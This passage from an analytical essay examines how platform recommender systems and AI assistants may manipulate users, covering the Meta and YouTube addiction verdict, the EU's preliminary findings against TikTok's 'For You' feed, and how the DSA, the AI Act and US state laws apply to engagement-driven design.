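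Facebook replied that a ranking change hadn't caused the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair response to the claim that the change created polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower point in the documents that staff believed the score rewarded hostile posts and told their managers.

### What published code leaves out

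X voluntarily publishes part of its ranking code. The 2023 release included numerical weights, but the January 2026 release omitted them. In the earlier example of two videos, changing a single weight reversed their order. Someone who has the formula without the weights can therefore tell that a predicted reply affects the ranking, but not which of two posts X would show first.

The code also omits the records of users' behaviour that shape the model's predictions, and the results of X's internal tests, which would show what the company knew when it chose the weights. Facebook's leaked memos reveal more in these respects, although outsiders can check code more easily than a memo's account of events.

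### Whether payment can change an assistant's answers

The main public records on conversational assistants are the companies' own promises. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them separate from its answers, that they would not influence those answers, and that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Anthropic said the following month that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It rejected advertisements in Claude partly because they would give a company a reason to prolong conversations.

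Payment can influence recommendations in other ways. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and that sellers paid a fee on completed sales. But if several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would compare them on price, quality, availability and whether they offered this checkout. A merchant could therefore gain an advantage by joining a scheme that earned OpenAI a fee. Buyers might still benefit, since the checkout saved them effort.

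These statements are not independent evidence of how an assistant ranks products, but they matter legally because American and European law forbids companies to mislead customers about their services. A company that promises independent answers and then sells influence over them risks a case like trivago's. It would be harder to sue if it had made no promise.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The American cases on compulsive use concern design more than false claims. A California woman, whom her lawyers called Kaley, sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. She alleged that they had intentionally hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia (distress about imagined or slight flaws in her appearance) and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous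 and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the jury added $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud. Kaley's lawyers had shown jurors internal Meta documents, one of which reportedly included the line, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." That line shows that someone at Meta wanted younger users, but it doesn't by itself show that the company knew its design would harm them.

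Meta and Google said they would contest the verdict. In June the trial judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The verdict doesn't bind the juries in more than 1,500 similar cases, though it may influence settlements.

Jurors could consider endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, but they were not asked whether the recommender's choices had harmed Kaley. The Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that they had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what users post. A recommender works mainly by choosing content, so the verdict is more informative about how the platforms delivered posts than about which ones they picked.

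Kaley also didn't have to prove that the platforms were the sole cause of her problems, only that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Meta pointed to her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endlessly scrolling Shorts for an average of one minute a day. If that figure is right, Shorts can explain little of her harm, although her lawyers also blamed autoplay and notifications.

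A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). That case concerned the state's consumer protection laws and the company's failure to protect children from sexual predators, so the verdict isn't a second finding that feeds are addictive.

### TikTok and the European Commission

The European Commission has so far made only preliminary findings about TikTok's design. In February 2026 it found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could put people into "autopilot mode" and lead to compulsive use. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested disabling endless scrolling over time and adding effective breaks, including at night.

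A Commission spokesperson said that TikTok was the platform children aged 13 to 18 used most after midnight, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (TRT World, *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*). These figures don't show how much of that use the design causes. The proposed breaks also need testing. On the Chinese video platform that promoted bedtime reminders, late-night use rose, apparently because the reminders gave the recommender more data about its users. A break that stops the feed might avoid this problem, since the recommender would collect no data during it.

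On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* added a finding that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The Commission believes this can harm vulnerable adults and children. It also found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it.

The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something. If a girl presses "not interested" on a dieting video but watches the next one to the end, TikTok would treat her viewing as the better guide to what she wants. The Commission doubts that pressing the button changes a user's feed enough.

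The Commission suggests that TikTok could rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. This would be a large change. Very few of Kuaishou's users answered its survey question, and a feed without viewing time would similarly have little information about people who rarely press anything.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and told Reuters that the November ones were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It can now respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm the findings. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

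### What the laws cover

The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The table compares the DSA's relevant articles with the EU's AI Act and two American state laws.

| Law | Deception | Nudging | Gradual change in beliefs or wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 25 | Yes | If it materially impairs free and informed choice | Not directly |
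| DSA Article 27 | No | Indirectly, by making platforms explain their ranking | No |
| DSA Article 38 | No | Indirectly, by offering a feed without profiling | Indirectly, for people who switch |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | If it creates a systemic risk | If it creates a systemic risk | If it threatens well-being or another protected interest |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | If significant harm is likely | Only subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques, with the same condition | Accumulated harm counts, but a changed taste alone doesn't |
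| California and New York laws on addictive feeds | No | By limiting personalised feeds for minors | Indirectly |

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, which include many misleading sales techniques. The Commission applied it in December 2025, when it fined X partly because anyone could buy a blue tick, which misled users about whose identity X had verified.

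Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main factors in their recommendations and explain why some count for more, but they don't have to publish the weights. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. Such an option may also do little to change people's views, since switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on them in the X experiment.

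Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, but only if they impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Video C's autoplay would probably be legal, because the user can see and stop it and loses only part of an evening. An assistant that secretly steered people into ruinous loans would be much more likely to be banned.

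None of these laws prohibits platforms from changing what people want. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA come closest, because they require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to mental well-being and elections. They can cover a feed that slowly makes teenagers unhappier with their bodies, which is the Commission's concern about TikTok. They probably wouldn't cover a feed that gradually led healthy adults to want more celebrity videos, even if the platform profited from the change.

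In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict showing "addictive feeds" to minors without a parent's consent. The laws define these feeds mainly by their use of data about the user, with exceptions, and require no evidence that a feed is addictive. The definition could therefore cover a personalised feed of maths lessons, and it would exclude a chronological feed even if a teenager couldn't stop using it.

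The EU is also working on a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission asked about addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation in its 2025 consultation, so the act could cover nudges that the DSA leaves to older consumer law. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that Europe needs binding design rules instead of quick fixes for individual platforms. Such rules would apply to every company at once, but a mistaken remedy would also affect all of them.

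### Objections to regulating feeds

Technology companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of speech. The US Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The court did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that says its software merely gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker free speech claim than one that acknowledges making editorial choices. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for the time being but blocked its rule on hiding like counts.

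Users also have an interest in speech, since a rule against recommending videos about sadness could keep a lonely teenager from finding people who have recovered from depression. The Commission's proposals avoid some of this problem by targeting signals and controls instead of banning subjects, though any change in the signals will also change which videos people see.

Harm from a feed is also much harder to prove than harm from a hotel ranking. In the trivago case, the court could use the cheapest offer for the same hotel as a baseline, and the parties could estimate the loss in dollars. Nobody has a record of what Kaley's adolescence would have been like without Instagram. Defendants can also point out that paying adults to use social media less improved their well-being only slightly on average. But average effects on adults are weak evidence about a child who was online all day.

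The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks before anyone proves an individual injury. That protects people sooner, but it also makes it easier for a regulator to require changes that don't help. To check whether a change helps, a regulator could ask TikTok to test a feed that doesn't use viewing time to choose videos on a random sample of consenting adults, and compare their sleep, mood and satisfaction with those of other users.

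Such a test would also measure what people lose without personalisation. Personalisation saves them from searching through millions of videos, and a feed without it isn't necessarily safer. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.
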